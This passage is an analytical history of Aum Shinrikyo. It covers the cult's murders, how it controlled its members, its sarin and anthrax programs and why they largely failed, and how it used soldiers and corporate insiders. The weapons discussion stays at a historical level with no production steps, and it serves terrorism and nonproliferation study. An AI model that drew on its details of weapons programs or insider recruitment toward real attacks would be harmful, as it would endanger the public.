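In October 1989 a weekly magazine began a seven-part series about Aum's treatment of its members and their families. Hundreds of relatives called the magazine, and some of them formed an association with Sakamoto as its lawyer. Danzig and colleagues think Sakamoto mainly wanted Aum to give up its more dangerous practices. He also recorded an interview with the broadcaster TBS. TBS showed the interview to Aum's leaders without telling him and dropped it when they complained.

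Sakamoto quarrelled with Aum's representatives at a meeting on 31 October and said he would take the matter to the public. Asahara then told Murai, Hayakawa, Okazaki, Niimi, Nakagawa and a bodyguard, Satoru Hashimoto, that they had no choice but to "poa" him. Danzig and colleagues do not say that Asahara asked for the men's opinions this time. They cite one account in which some of the planners were eager because the murder was a chance to prove their loyalty and rise in the group. Okazaki held a higher position than Hayakawa and Murai, who were both challenging him for it.

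The plan was to ambush Sakamoto on his way home and make his death look natural. Nakagawa, as a doctor, was to give him a lethal injection. But the day they had chosen, 3 November, was a public holiday, and Sakamoto stayed home with his wife and one-year-old son. The men entered the flat in the early hours of the next morning and killed all three, because they thought this was the only way to avoid discovery. They buried the bodies in separate prefectures. During the struggle Nakagawa lost the Aum badge that relatives later found.

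Asahara was pleased when the men reported back. He told them that they had done the family a service and that all three souls would be reborn in a higher world. A few days later he called them back, and a senior aide read out the relevant criminal law, which carried the death penalty, though nobody mentioned Sakamoto. The men could feel that they had done good, but they also knew they would be hanged if any of them talked.

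The table shows the men whom Danzig and colleagues name as having carried out each crime.

| Name | Burning of Majima's body, September 1988 | Murder of Taguchi, February 1989 | Murder of the Sakamoto family, November 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murai | yes | yes | yes |
| Hayakawa | yes | yes | yes |
| Okazaki | yes | yes | yes |
| Niimi | | yes | yes |
| Toshihiro Ouchi | | yes | |
| Hashimoto | | | yes |
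| Nakagawa | | | yes |

Newcomers were in the minority both times. When Nakagawa and Hashimoto went to Sakamoto's flat, the other four had already strangled a man together. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, argues that each lesser crime weakened the men's inhibitions about the next, and that their complicity made it harder for them to think of leaving. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so this is not an independent finding, but the table fits the argument well.

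### Nakagawa's cell

Nakagawa had been a renunciate for nine weeks. According to Fair Observer, he said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him for the killing, because he believed only a person at a high spiritual level could save others in this way. Twenty years later, he told Danzig's team that the murders had left him "nervous and depressed". These statements are compatible, because he felt elated at being chosen and distressed after he had killed.

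Murai reported Nakagawa's condition to Asahara, who ordered him into a solitary cell barely large enough to lie down in. Nakagawa spent a month there with a screen playing Asahara's sermons day and night, and saw nobody except the two people who brought his food. By the end, he said, he felt "mentally stable". When the interviewers asked whether the treatment had worked, he replied that it had built up his trust in Asahara.

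Hashimoto was also badly depressed, but Asahara dealt with him by taking him in his arms. Nakagawa said Asahara could affect people in this way and had controlled Hashimoto's mind. The trial reporter's article describes a man, evidently Hashimoto, who first entered an Aum building to persuade a friend to leave. He was later sentenced to death for the Sakamoto murders and the Matsumoto sarin attack.

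Danzig's team asked Nakagawa whether anything had troubled him after that, and whether he had regretted the later violence. He answered, "Unfortunately, no."

The evidence that the cell produced this result is weak. Nakagawa's distress might have faded without it, as Hashimoto's apparently did. Niimi was also troubled, though less so, and no source mentions a cell in his case. Two other things may have mattered more than the month of sermons. The man who had ordered the murders comforted both Nakagawa and Hashimoto, and neither seems to have discussed the murders with anyone outside the group.

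Nakagawa eventually felt remorse. A Tokyo court sentenced him to death in October 2003 (Bickers, *Japan/Cult*, 2003). On death row he wrote a letter in English to "future terrorists", asking them to stop of their own accord. He warned that they would "fall into deep despair if they see the result of their attack" (The Japan Times, 2020).

### Turning against the public

Joyu told Danzig's team that Asahara came to believe in 1989 that he should hasten Armageddon, the final war he had prophesied, instead of waiting for it. The election of February 1990 then seemed to offer a way to control the country without attacking society. Asahara decided before the vote that losing would be a sign from the gods to go ahead with the destruction.

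Renunciates had left society when they joined Aum, and many disliked the idea of standing for parliament. Asahara told them in September 1989 that time was short and that spiritual work alone could no longer prevent the catastrophe. They campaigned hard. The Japan Times (2015) described a young member who handed out leaflets all day on one meal and a couple of hours' sleep.

Asahara seemed shocked to receive only 1,783 votes. His campaign had cost about $7 million, and newspapers had mocked it. On 11 March he told his followers that Freemasons and Jews were secretly conspiring to rule the world and crush Aum. He predicted that a great disaster, perhaps a nuclear explosion or a biological attack, would soon strike the public. Danzig and colleagues think the defeat confirmed his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving.

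Contempt for outsiders spread among the members. One of them later told Haruki Murakami that renunciates did not care if they drove into an outsider's car, because they thought the damage hardly mattered next to their work of liberating humanity.

Aum had already killed four people before the election, and Asahara had spoken of an army in 1989, but Bleek calls the election the apparent trigger for Aum's shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. The defeat changed whom Aum was willing to kill. The earlier victims were Taguchi and Sakamoto, who had each threatened to expose Aum, and Sakamoto's wife and son, who died because they were in the flat. From the spring of 1990, members tried to poison people in Tokyo who had done Aum no harm but did not follow it. The doctrine of poa needed little change to justify these attacks. Fair Observer describes the resulting view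 as one without innocents, in which everyone was either devoted to the truth or guilty of rejecting it.

A dispute with villagers then gave members more reason to feel persecuted. In May 1990 Aum used a front company to buy land in Namino, a village in southern Japan, and started building without the necessary permits. The villagers had heard about the Sakamoto case and were furious. Police arrested three of Aum's leaders that October and held them for about fifty days. The village denied the commune telephone lines, water and sewerage. Shops refused to sell it food, and schools turned its children away. Members who lived through this hostility had little reason to doubt Asahara when he spoke of enemies. Most of them did not know that he planned to make chemical weapons on the site.

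### Those who objected or left

Okazaki, one of the three men involved from the beginning, ran away around the time of the election with about $1.5 million of Aum's money. He later bargained with Asahara, demanding part of it in return for his silence. He had helped commit two sets of murders, so he could not go to the police without risking his own life, and Asahara could not expose him either. Their shared guilt kept Okazaki quiet for years, even though he had given up on Aum. He too received a death sentence. WWRN's *Day of Judgment* quotes a letter from his detention cell in which he offered to explain how "such a monster came to exist".

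In Aum's early years, the danger of leaving seems to have depended mostly on what a person knew. Many renunciates left after the campaign because working in the outside world had reminded them of their old lives, and probably few of them knew anything that would send a leader to prison.

By 1994 leaving had become more dangerous. The World Religions and Spirituality Project records that Aum's leaders covered up another accidental death in June 1993, and that in 1994 members killed dissidents and kidnapped people who tried to flee. That December, members attacked an 83-year-old man who had sheltered five people who had left Aum, and killed a 28-year-old office worker whom they suspected of informing the police. In February 1995 they seized a follower's brother on a Tokyo street. Japan's Ministry of Justice states that he died the next day from the anaesthetics they had given him.

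Fear of hell also kept people from leaving. Several former members told the trial reporter that they had tried to leave but returned because they still dreaded eternal damnation. Accounts differ on how many members left. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Sect Uses Pain to Impel Faith*, written just after the subway attack, found that few seemed to have defected, while Fair Observer describes high turnover. Fair Observer's description is more convincing because people who drift away from a group early seldom announce it.

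Open refusal was rare among the men at the top. Danzig and colleagues found no leader who hesitated to move from killing chosen victims to killing people at random, and only one or two whose doubts changed what they did. The objections they recorded were mostly practical. Tsuchiya, the chemist, was reluctant when Murai asked him for a very large quantity of sarin, and in 1994 Murai rebuked him for criticising a colleague's method. But the researchers mostly interviewed men who had stayed and taken part. Anyone who had refused on principle would probably have left or died before 1995, so the sample may make the leadership look more unanimous than it was.

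Nakagawa, who was also the family's doctor, said that the women closest to Asahara disliked the weapons programs. They had been powerful in the 1980s but had lost their say in major decisions by 1992. Joyu thought that Asahara did not trust women to keep secrets. But Asahara's wife received a six-year prison sentence for her part in the murder of a former follower, according to a report carried by CESNUR, an Italian research centre on new religions.

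### What the other members knew

Since the leaders did the killing and most of the weapons work themselves, ordinary members learned little about either. Renunciates received no news from outside and slept very little. Some members did help with the weapons, including about a hundred who built or worked in Aum's chemical plant. Bleek thinks that many such helpers did not know what they were contributing to, which would make them unwitting participants.

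Others knew part of the truth and had a false explanation for it. In June 1993 Murai told Tsuchiya that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons, and asked him to find out how to identify the weapons. Murai then asked him to make a little sarin for testing. Tsuchiya says he did not try to hide the work because he saw nothing illegal in it. When Tsuchiya noticed a strange smell at the commune in March 1994, Murai said it proved Aum was under attack. Asahara made the same claim about smells that came from Aum's own plant.

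Tsuchiya had an obvious interest in appearing ignorant, but he told the court he had concluded that a small group facing a modern army needed chemical weapons to deter it. He therefore knew he was making a weapon, but claims he did not know Aum would use it first. Danzig and colleagues report this defensive outlook among the lower ranks too, who expected to be attacked with the same kinds of weapons their leaders were developing.

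### Explanations of the violence

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *Destroying the World to Save It* (2000), emphasised Asahara's control over his disciples' inner lives and their belief that the world had to end so that a purer one could begin. The religion scholar Ian Reader, in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), put more weight on doctrine and on Aum's conflicts with surrounding society. Fair Observer's article makes a similar argument. Danzig and colleagues stress the hierarchy, in which members treated Asahara's orders as the will of a god, and how shared crimes bound the leaders together. Their history of the early crimes relies heavily on Reader's book, so their agreement with him about what happened is not independent confirmation.

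Reader's account best explains the 1988 cover-up. An accidental death was dangerous to Aum because it faced hostile families and hoped for registration. The leaders agreed to the cover-up out of deference to Asahara. Shared guilt can't explain their agreement, because they had not yet committed a crime together, but it does explain why nobody reported the cover-up afterwards.

Doctrine best explains why some of the killers felt they had done right. Niimi told prosecutors during questioning that he felt this way, although saying so could only count against him. Fair Observer says disciples encouraged ideas such as poa because these gave them higher spiritual status and power over life and death. If so, Asahara did not simply impose the violence on them, a view that Nakagawa's elation supports. The Japanese courts also held the disciples responsible, and rejected mind control as a reason to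 reduce their sentences.

Shimazono places the roots of the violence earlier, in beliefs that Aum held from the start. In 1985, Asahara said that the god Shiva had appointed him to lead "the armies of the gods". Members also worshipped Asahara intensely and regarded the visible world as an illusion. These beliefs probably made killing easier to justify. But other religious leaders in Japan also preached about a coming apocalypse in the 1980s, and their followers did not make nerve gas, so such beliefs can't have been enough to cause the violence. If Majima had not died, Aum's leaders would not have had the secret that led them to murder Taguchi.

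Lifton's emphasis on control fits Nakagawa's month in the cell and daily life in the communes, where members lacked sleep and outside news. It fits some of the testimony less well. Asahara took many of his ideas from cartoons and an occult magazine, and one witness told a court that members recognised the sources and thought the ideas were silly. The trial reporter also found that members learned to hide the doubts they could not get rid of. Members who privately thought Asahara foolish were not under total control, but they still obeyed him because they had learned that disagreement was useless or dangerous. This is closer to what Danzig and colleagues describe.

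The hierarchy also explains the timing of some decisions that conflict with society cannot explain. Asahara returned to military plans in late 1992, and Joyu could not name any event that had prompted the change. Nakagawa said that everything depended on Asahara's mood. Nobody in the group could overrule Asahara, so a change in his mood was enough to restart a weapons program.

Shared guilt is a better explanation for the men of 1989, who had killed together and could not safely leave, than for the subway attackers. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* reports that four of the five men who released the sarin had never taken part in a murder before. One of the five was a doctor and the others had scientific training, so they understood what the poison would do to the passengers. The article reports that none of them showed reluctance.

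## What Aum's experts achieved with chemical and biological weapons

The sarin these five men released was poor by Aum's own standards. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it was about half as potent as the sarin members had used in Matsumoto nine months earlier, and Tsuchiya had made purer batches before that. Aum's leaders had ordered the group's stock destroyed in January 1995 because they feared a raid. When Asahara decided on the subway attack in March, Tsuchiya and Endo had two days to make more.

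Even so, the attack was the most destructive thing Aum's experts achieved, after five years of work on weapons and many millions of dollars in spending. The biological program, slightly older than the chemical one, carried out dozens of attacks but, as far as anyone knows, never infected or poisoned anybody.

### One chemist and a factory

Murai started the chemical work at Namino in the summer of 1990. After the arrests there that October, the remaining leaders expected a raid, so members took the facility apart and removed every trace of weapons. Two years later, Murai set up a small laboratory for Tsuchiya at Kamikuishiki, probably to make drugs for religious rituals.

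After Murai's warning in June 1993, Tsuchiya read up on chemical weapons in his old university's library, and by the end of the summer he had made a small amount of sarin. The police at first believed he had invented his own method, and others suspected that Russians had supplied one. Danzig and colleagues reviewed his work and concluded that he had cleverly adapted what earlier chemists had done.

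Murai then asked for about 70 tonnes of sarin. That amount required a factory, but Tsuchiya was a laboratory researcher. Aum built one anyway and called it Satyan 7, after the Sanskrit word for truth. Murai and Tsuchiya planned it with another member, Kazuyoshi Takizawa, and Asahara wanted it to produce two tonnes a day. Members worked around the clock, and the leaders declared the factory finished in September 1993. About a hundred members helped to build or run it, and the United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million.

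The factory never made any sarin. The builders had hurried the welding, and corrosive, poisonous liquids leaked onto the floor. A serious accident on 9 July 1994 spilled harmful liquid inside and outside the building, and villagers complained of a strange smell. Another accident followed in November, and work ended in late December, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. Soon afterwards, members hung plastic sheeting over the outside of the building and put a statue of the Buddha at the entrance to hide its purpose.

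The first edition of the Danzig study, published in 2011, stated that Aum had made a small amount of sarin by mass-production methods. Danzig and colleagues withdrew this claim in the 2012 edition after further interviews. They now think that only the earlier stages of production ever worked properly in the factory, and that the sarin Aum used came from the laboratory. This would mean that a hundred people working in a building worth millions produced nothing usable, and that a few insiders in the laboratory made more than Danzig and colleagues had first thought.

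It is unclear how close the factory came to mass production. The Ministry of Justice describes it as nearly completed. Nakagawa told the interviewers that Aum would have achieved mass production in a few more years. He blamed the delay on Murai and Takizawa, who he thought could not manage a project of that size and had tried to run the factory like a large laboratory. Nakagawa had watched the work from inside and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Aum's prospects, but he was a physician, not an engineer, and he was guessing about what Aum would have done. His estimate also depends on the police leaving the factory alone.

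In the autumn of 1993 Aum's leaders told Tsuchiya to make a kilogram of sarin and assigned him four assistants, chosen because they could keep a secret: Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend, Murai's wife and a bodyguard. Tsuchiya said he could not refuse the assistants because they outranked him. By his account, Nakagawa made a mistake in early 1994 that left one batch impure. Tsuchiya put the later output at around 30 kilograms, less than a two-thousandth of what Murai had asked for but enough for the attack in Matsumoto.

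Aum was much better at making sarin than at hitting its intended targets with it. In late 1993, members tried twice to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the head of Soka Gakkai, a much larger rival religion, and failed both times. Before the second attempt, Takizawa warned Murai that the equipment he had designed would catch fire. Murai told him to build it as ordered, and it caught fire during the attack. Murai and Tomomitsu Niimi fled, and Niimi was so badly poisoned that he needed antidotes to survive. In Matsumoto, a light wind carried the gas away from the judges and into their neighbours' homes.

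Tsuchiya also made small amounts of other nerve agents, which members used against individuals. Bleek describes these attacks as consistently unsuccessful, and so do Danzig and colleagues in their main text, but their chronology records that one of these agents killed the suspected police informer in December 1994. Members also injured at least two other people this way, although most of their attacks failed.

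Some accounts say Aum also tested nerve agents on sheep. Asahara and 24 followers spent eight days in Western Australia in September 1993, mainly to look for uranium on a remote sheep station Aum had acquired. Australian police later found 29 dead sheep there and traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind, and concluded that Aum had tested nerve agents on the animals. Nakagawa called this an internet rumour, and Tsuchiya said he had never heard of it. Danzig and colleagues asked an independent chemist to review the evidence, and he was not convinced because the police had not reported checking whether a rotting sheep could produce the same traces. Danzig and colleagues leave the question open. Aum had a policy against animal experiments, which could be a reason to doubt the story or could explain why someone would have gone to Australia to do the test.

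### Five years of failed biological attacks

Endo, who ran the biological program, had studied viruses in graduate school before leaving to join Aum, but the toxin Asahara wanted came from bacteria. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig said Endo had little skill in producing dangerous bacteria, Global Security Newswire reported. Danzig and colleagues think Endo understood bacteria mostly from books.

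Between March and July 1990, Endo's team made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they hoped, but had not confirmed, was poisonous. Members released it near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and almost drowned, but had no symptoms afterwards.

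The program stopped with the arrests of October 1990. Endo started again in 1992, this time with the bacterium that causes anthrax, and again Aum produced tonnes of material before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. In the summer of 1993, members released some of it from Aum's building in Kameido, a crowded district of Tokyo. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, the local health authority counted 41 complaints about the smell on 30 June and 118 the next day. Some residents felt sick or vomited, but none are known to have caught anthrax. Years later, scientists analysed samples from the site and found that the bacteria were a harmless strain.

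Both Joyu and Nakagawa told Danzig's interviewers that the people involved knew they had started with harmless bacteria but believed Endo had since made them deadly. Joyu recalled that Endo had him look at the bacteria through a microscope and told him their shape proved they were deadly. Joyu had studied telecommunications, so he was poorly placed to dispute this. Nakagawa and Hayakawa each said they had doubts, because several members, themselves included, had accidentally breathed in the material and stayed healthy.

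Endo said that the equipment used in the attacks had killed the bacteria. Other members thought that the bacteria had been useless from the start. A bacteriologist might have settled the matter quickly, but Aum could not consult one without revealing what it was doing. Danzig and colleagues write that neither they nor Aum's leaders know whether Endo had dangerous bacteria and lost them, had them and could not grow them, or never had any. Bleek thinks Endo most likely never had any, and adds that Aum faced so many other obstacles that the attacks would probably have failed anyway.

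The chemists could learn from their mistakes more easily than Endo's biological weapons team. They could find out quickly how pure a batch was, and therefore roughly how deadly. Niimi's poisoning in December 1993 also convinced many people in Aum that the sarin worked. Endo's team had no comparable result, so they could explain each failure however they liked.

By August 1993, according to Nakagawa, Asahara was paying more attention to chemical weapons and taking Endo's biological program less seriously. Endo kept arguing for it. Members used both sarin and Endo's toxin in the first attempt on Ikeda, which made little practical sense, and Danzig and colleagues suspect that Endo wanted to be able to claim some of the credit. On 15 March 1995, five days before the subway attack, members released the toxin at Kasumigaseki station, but that attack also failed. Asahara eventually theorized that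 Americans had been warning about biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting time on it.

### Trust, rank and impossible orders

Danzig and colleagues point out that a government or company can advertise for a specialist, but Aum's leaders chose only among believers they trusted. The researchers expect other secret groups to face the same difficulty, because limiting the number of people who know about a weapons program makes it safer from the police but leaves it with less skill to draw on.

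The size of Aum's membership therefore mattered less than it seems. Some people in its science ministry may well have known more about running a chemical plant than Murai did, but the leaders could not safely ask. A hundred helpers who did not know what a factory was for could not point out what was wrong with it.

Endo's seniority made this worse. He and Tsuchiya held the same spiritual rank, one level below the top, but Endo had become a renunciate three years earlier and had a much stronger position. When Aum set up its ministries in 1994, he became health minister, with Tsuchiya under him. Danzig and colleagues attribute Endo's standing mostly to his religious work and the money he had helped raise, and only secondarily to his biology. They describe Tsuchiya as a quiet junior whom the others saw as a supplier of technical skill. As a result, the biological program continued despite repeated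 failures, while Tsuchiya, who had produced a working weapon, had almost no say in how Aum developed or used it.

According to Global Security Newswire, the study found that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. They did much of the work themselves, so few people could contradict them. Takizawa did contradict Murai about the fire, but Murai overruled him.

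Asahara's orders would have strained a competent organisation. He demanded attacks at short notice and set impossible production targets. When a European supplier quoted a two-month wait for some equipment, he told members to build it themselves. Their version broke down repeatedly, including just before a planned attack on the parade for the Crown Prince's wedding in June 1993. Tsuchiya had to make sarin alongside many other products, including LSD and explosives, and Asahara's interests kept changing. According to Joyu, Asahara urged the senior men at a meeting in early 1993 to read science fiction and turn what they imagined into weapons. They talked about plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Bleek reports that several members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

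*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) similarly attributes the failure of Aum's more complicated engineering to fantasies that nobody checked, limits imposed by the group's ideology and a leader who kept changing his mind.

One of those limits was the belief that Aum should make everything itself. Danzig and colleagues think this came partly from secrecy and partly from a conviction that home-made goods were quicker and cheaper. They also suggest that Asahara valued self-sufficiency for its own sake. Aum did not follow the rule strictly. Its front companies bought chemicals in bulk, it rented laboratory equipment from a well-known Japanese firm, and it looked for experts in Russia. It was most reluctant to turn to outsiders when an order might lead investigators back to it, so it often did without help where its own members were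 weakest.

Strict obedience also let Asahara start a weapons program with a single order, assign a hundred people to it and fund it without justifying the expense to anyone. A more open organisation would probably have managed the work better, but its members would also have had more chances to question why they were making nerve gas.

### Police pressure

Aum's leaders kept working even though they repeatedly and accidentally exposed themselves and their helpers to the substances they made. Fear of the police interrupted the work several times but did not change their plans.

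| Date | What worried Aum | What Aum did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | Police arrested three leaders over the land at Namino | Dismantled its chemical and biological facilities |
| July 1993 | Neighbours in Kameido complained and officials came to the building | Moved the biological work to Kamikuishiki |
| January 1995 | A newspaper reported a sarin-related residue near the commune | Destroyed its sarin and halted the weapons work |
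| March 1995 | Police prepared to raid Aum's buildings | Attacked the subway with hastily made sarin |

None of these events began as an investigation into weapons. The police who made the arrests at Namino were investigating a land deal and did not know what Aum was building there, but Aum's leaders assumed they did. Danzig said at the launch of the study that "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor" in programs like these, and Aum's fear probably delayed it more than anything the police discovered. The arrests and lawsuits over Namino also took up much of the leaders' time, which slowed the weapons work because the leaders were doing most of it themselves.

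The police could have done much more. In Kameido, Aum's members refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious danger apart from the smell. According to Bleek, police took samples from the area, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A year later, police in Matsumoto found weedkiller at the home of one of the victims and concentrated on him instead of Aum. Even after the police connected sarin with Kamikuishiki, they needed evidence of a particular murder, attack or kidnapping, because Japan had no law against making poison gas. A fingerprint then linked an Aum member to a kidnapping, and the police planned their raid for 22 March 1995.

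The newspaper report on New Year's Day probably saved many lives. Members destroyed about 20 litres of sarin, roughly three times as much as Tsuchiya later made for the subway. The clean-up lasted until the end of February, and Nakagawa remembered going without sleep for the first three days. Danzig and colleagues believe the subway attack would have killed many more people if Aum had still had its purer stock.

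The police were right not to hold back, even though the coming raid is the reason Aum attacked the subway when it did. Aum had already used sarin in Matsumoto when no raid was threatened, and Asahara wanted far more of it than he had. If the police had waited, Aum would probably have attacked later with a larger and purer supply. It would have been better still to raid Aum without warning in 1994.

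### What the failures show

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that Aum failed to produce a working biological weapon, despite its money and motivation, because mass killing with such weapons is much harder than many people had claimed. Terrorists have to obtain a dangerous organism, which Aum apparently never did, and then spread it effectively, which takes different skills. He also thinks cults may be particularly unsuited to the task, because scientific judgement suffers in a paranoid and sometimes violent group given to fantasy.

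Rosenau was sceptical at a time of considerable alarm. In the years after the subway attack, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American officials and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. By the time of the review, about 25 years later, nothing on the scale they feared had happened. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, had complained that writers were copying false claims about Aum's program from one another. The sceptical view is still common. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a 2025 paper about another group, cites Aum as evidence that large biological attacks are very difficult even for a wealthy organisation with scientific expertise.

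Danzig and colleagues accept that Aum was often incompetent but find its persistence more worrying. After a failure, the members usually redesigned something and tried again. They changed organisms, moved from biological to chemical weapons, and replaced the equipment that had caught fire in 1993 with a much better version for the Matsumoto attack. Danzig and colleagues conclude that a group with enough time to learn by trial and error can eventually succeed, and they warn against taking comfort in early failures. They compare strange groups with violent ideas to the chambers in Russian roulette, where most are empty, a few are loaded, and it is hard to tell which.

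*Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* shows how hard it is to judge a group's capability from partial evidence. It points out that an observer who knew only about Aum's search for uranium would have thought the group odd but basically harmless, while one who knew only about the sarin would have called it a capable organisation close to industrial production. The researchers interviewed insiders for years and still had to correct their first edition.

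The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Rosenau wrote about biological weapons and the best evidence for Danzig's warning comes from chemical ones. Aum started from nothing in chemistry in 1992 and had carried out two deadly attacks by 1995. It was just as persistent in biology, but after five years Endo was no closer to a working weapon than when he started. Persistence seems to have helped only where someone could recognise and correct mistakes.

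Aum was already rich, determined and violent when it failed in 1990. The difference in 1993 was Tsuchiya, who made his first sarin within weeks of Murai's request. Nakagawa's prediction that the factory would have succeeded in a few years also depends on having someone with the right skills, since Murai and Takizawa would have had to learn how to run a factory or make way for someone who could.

Danzig and his co-authors attribute the difference between the programs partly to tacit knowledge, which they think biologists need more than chemists do. Some scholars consider this contrast too sharp. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 paper on the debate over misuse of synthetic biology, cites research according to which tacit knowledge matters in every branch of science, and even in using a bread machine that comes with instructions. Aum's factory supports the critics'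 view, because the men who ran it could not make Tsuchiya's working laboratory method succeed on a large scale, even though they could ask him for help. With only one virologist and one chemist to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to their fields rather than to the men themselves.

Anthrax spores posted to American politicians and news organisations in 2001 killed five people. Investigators attributed the letters to a researcher in the US government's biodefence program, who died before he could stand trial. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts this as the only successful attack with a highly dangerous organism in that period, and states that the researcher took the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked. If the investigators were right, one trained insider with authorised access did what Aum, with all its money and followers,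 had failed to do. Danzig and colleagues similarly consider organisations more dangerous than Aum if they have a government behind them or many experienced biologists among their members.

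## Aum's attempts to use soldiers, company employees and foreign specialists

Aum's scientists lost access to outside laboratories and companies when they moved into the communes, and could then offer only their knowledge. A soldier or company researcher was more useful if he kept his job, because he could let someone into a building or pass on news that scientists in the communes could not get.

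By 1994 Aum was using soldiers, company employees and foreign specialists, mostly through its intelligence ministry, which was headed by Yoshihiro Inoue, a man in his mid-twenties. *The Cult at the End of the World* (Kaplan and Marshall, 1996) ranks the ministry second in importance only to Murai's science ministry, and says Inoue's most important mission was stealing data from high-technology companies.

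Some of the people Aum used were believers. Others did paid work for it, and many did not know whom they were helping.

| Who | Why they helped | What Aum gained |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Belief | Help with burglaries, military training, a warning of the police raid |
| Police officers | Belief, according to former members | Nothing confirmed |
| Mitsubishi researcher | Probably belief | Entry to a research centre, data of doubtful value |
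| Employee of a Russian nuclear institute | Belief | Nothing confirmed |
| Russian officials | Hope of aid, or bribes, according to press reports | Introductions, visas, respectability |
| Russian helicopter engineers | Pay | Lessons in maintenance |
| Australian estate agent and geologist | Pay, apparently without knowing Aum's purpose | Land and supplies |
| Buyers of Aum's software | They did not know who had written it | Income and some confidential data |

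Much of the evidence comes from the 1995 staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff interviewed former Aum members and read Japanese government documents, but they finished before most of the trials had ended and withheld some of their sources. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, finds some exaggeration in what senators and witnesses said at the accompanying hearings. The report is most useful where it separates what the staff confirmed from what newspapers alleged, which it does carefully for Russia but less carefully for Japan.

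### Soldiers and police officers

Former members told the Senate staff that Aum had recruited about 100 people from Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, and that 60 of them had already left the service. The military acknowledged only 20, including former members. The military had an obvious reason to understate the number, and ordinary members of a secretive group could hardly have known the total. The staff thought the true figure was somewhat above 20. Aum was especially interested in the First Airborne Brigade, an elite parachute unit, and wiretapped its commander's house.

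At least one non-commissioned officer from the brigade worked closely with Inoue. According to the staff, serving or former soldiers helped to burgle a Tokyo police office for driver's licence records in November 1994, and took part in the Mitsubishi break-in a month later. Shortly before the subway attack, they also helped to firebomb Aum's own Tokyo headquarters in an attempt to win the group public sympathy. In these crimes Aum used the soldiers' training and nerve more than their jobs, since a paratrooper's job gives no right to enter a police records office.

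Former members also described a training camp in Japan where three brothers, all serving soldiers, taught about 200 members in groups of 50. The trainees heard that Aum was going to make a war film and wanted them to look realistic. If this account is right, the trainees did not know what the training was for.

The soldiers' jobs did help Aum in March 1995. The Senate staff reviewed documents showing that members of the military had told Aum about the coming police raid, and concluded that the warning led to the subway attack. The military had given the Tokyo police chemical protection gear the week before, so soldiers had a way of finding out about the raid. The staff date the planned raid to 20 March, the day of the attack, while later accounts give 22 March. Aum already had good reason to expect a raid, but the soldiers could tell it that one was close. This warning, which they could give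 simply by talking, was probably the most valuable thing any insider gave Aum.

Aum also had members in the police. Former members remembered at least two serving officers, a sergeant and an assistant inspector, but the staff gave no example of anything police members did for the group. The burglary for licence records suggests that they could not or would not look the information up. Ten days after the subway attack, a gunman badly wounded the head of the National Police Agency. In 1996 a Tokyo policeman who had belonged to Aum confessed to the shooting, but prosecutors did not find the confession reliable, and he never stood trial. A man from outside Aum later confessed as well.

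Aum also hoped to recruit people in the Prime Minister's office, especially those who handled government and economic statistics. The staff did not know whether it had succeeded.

### The break-ins at Mitsubishi and NEC

On 25 May 1995 police arrested a 27-year-old sergeant from the parachute regiment and a 38-year-old senior researcher at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds tanks, fighter aircraft and warships for the Japanese military. The Los Angeles Times' *Pair Tied to Cult Arrested for Allegedly Seeking Secrets* (1995) reports that police accused both men of trespassing at the Hiroshima research centre where the researcher worked. According to Japanese news accounts, the researcher sneaked the sergeant into the building on 28 December 1994, and the sergeant used a portable computer to try to copy weapons secrets from the company's machines. Police believed that Inoue had planned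 the operation. The military dismissed the sergeant shortly before his arrest.

It is unclear what Aum was looking for or what it got. The Senate staff write in one passage that the intruders wanted documents on tanks and artillery, and in another that they broke in several times for research on lasers. Mitsubishi admitted that someone had taken material but denied that it concerned defence, and said it kept no military secrets at the site. The company had a reason to play down the theft, since its reputation was at stake, but there is no sign that the data helped Aum to build anything, and Asahara never got the laser weapons he wanted.

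The researcher was probably a believer. The staff listed him as an Aum member, but this is weak evidence because the same list includes the man who stabbed Murai. Better evidence is that he was risking a senior position and none of these accounts mentions a payment. His part in the crime was small but hard to replace, because the sergeant could operate a computer but needed an employee to get him inside without breaking in.

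A month earlier, followers had broken into a laser laboratory at the electronics company NEC. One of them left his laptop and floppy disks behind, and the police used these to trace him. When they arrested him, they found sketches of the interiors of six major electronics companies and the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. Police suspected that employees had supplied the sketches.

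If they were right, Aum had found a way to use followers who might have refused to help with a burglary. An employee who draws a plan of his office for a fellow believer takes little risk and may not ask what it is for. There is no evidence that the leaders consulted members who worked at chemical companies about the failing sarin factory.

### Officials and followers in Russia

Aum's largest foreign effort was in Russia and began as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Senate staff could confirm few of the many claims about it in the Japanese and Russian press, and they relied on an official Japanese document for their account of the first meetings. In the autumn of 1991 Aum offered aid to Russia through a Russian business person in Tokyo who was asking many organisations for help. That December the business person and Hayakawa met Oleg Lobov, who headed a Russian-Japanese college and later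 became secretary of Russia's Security Council.

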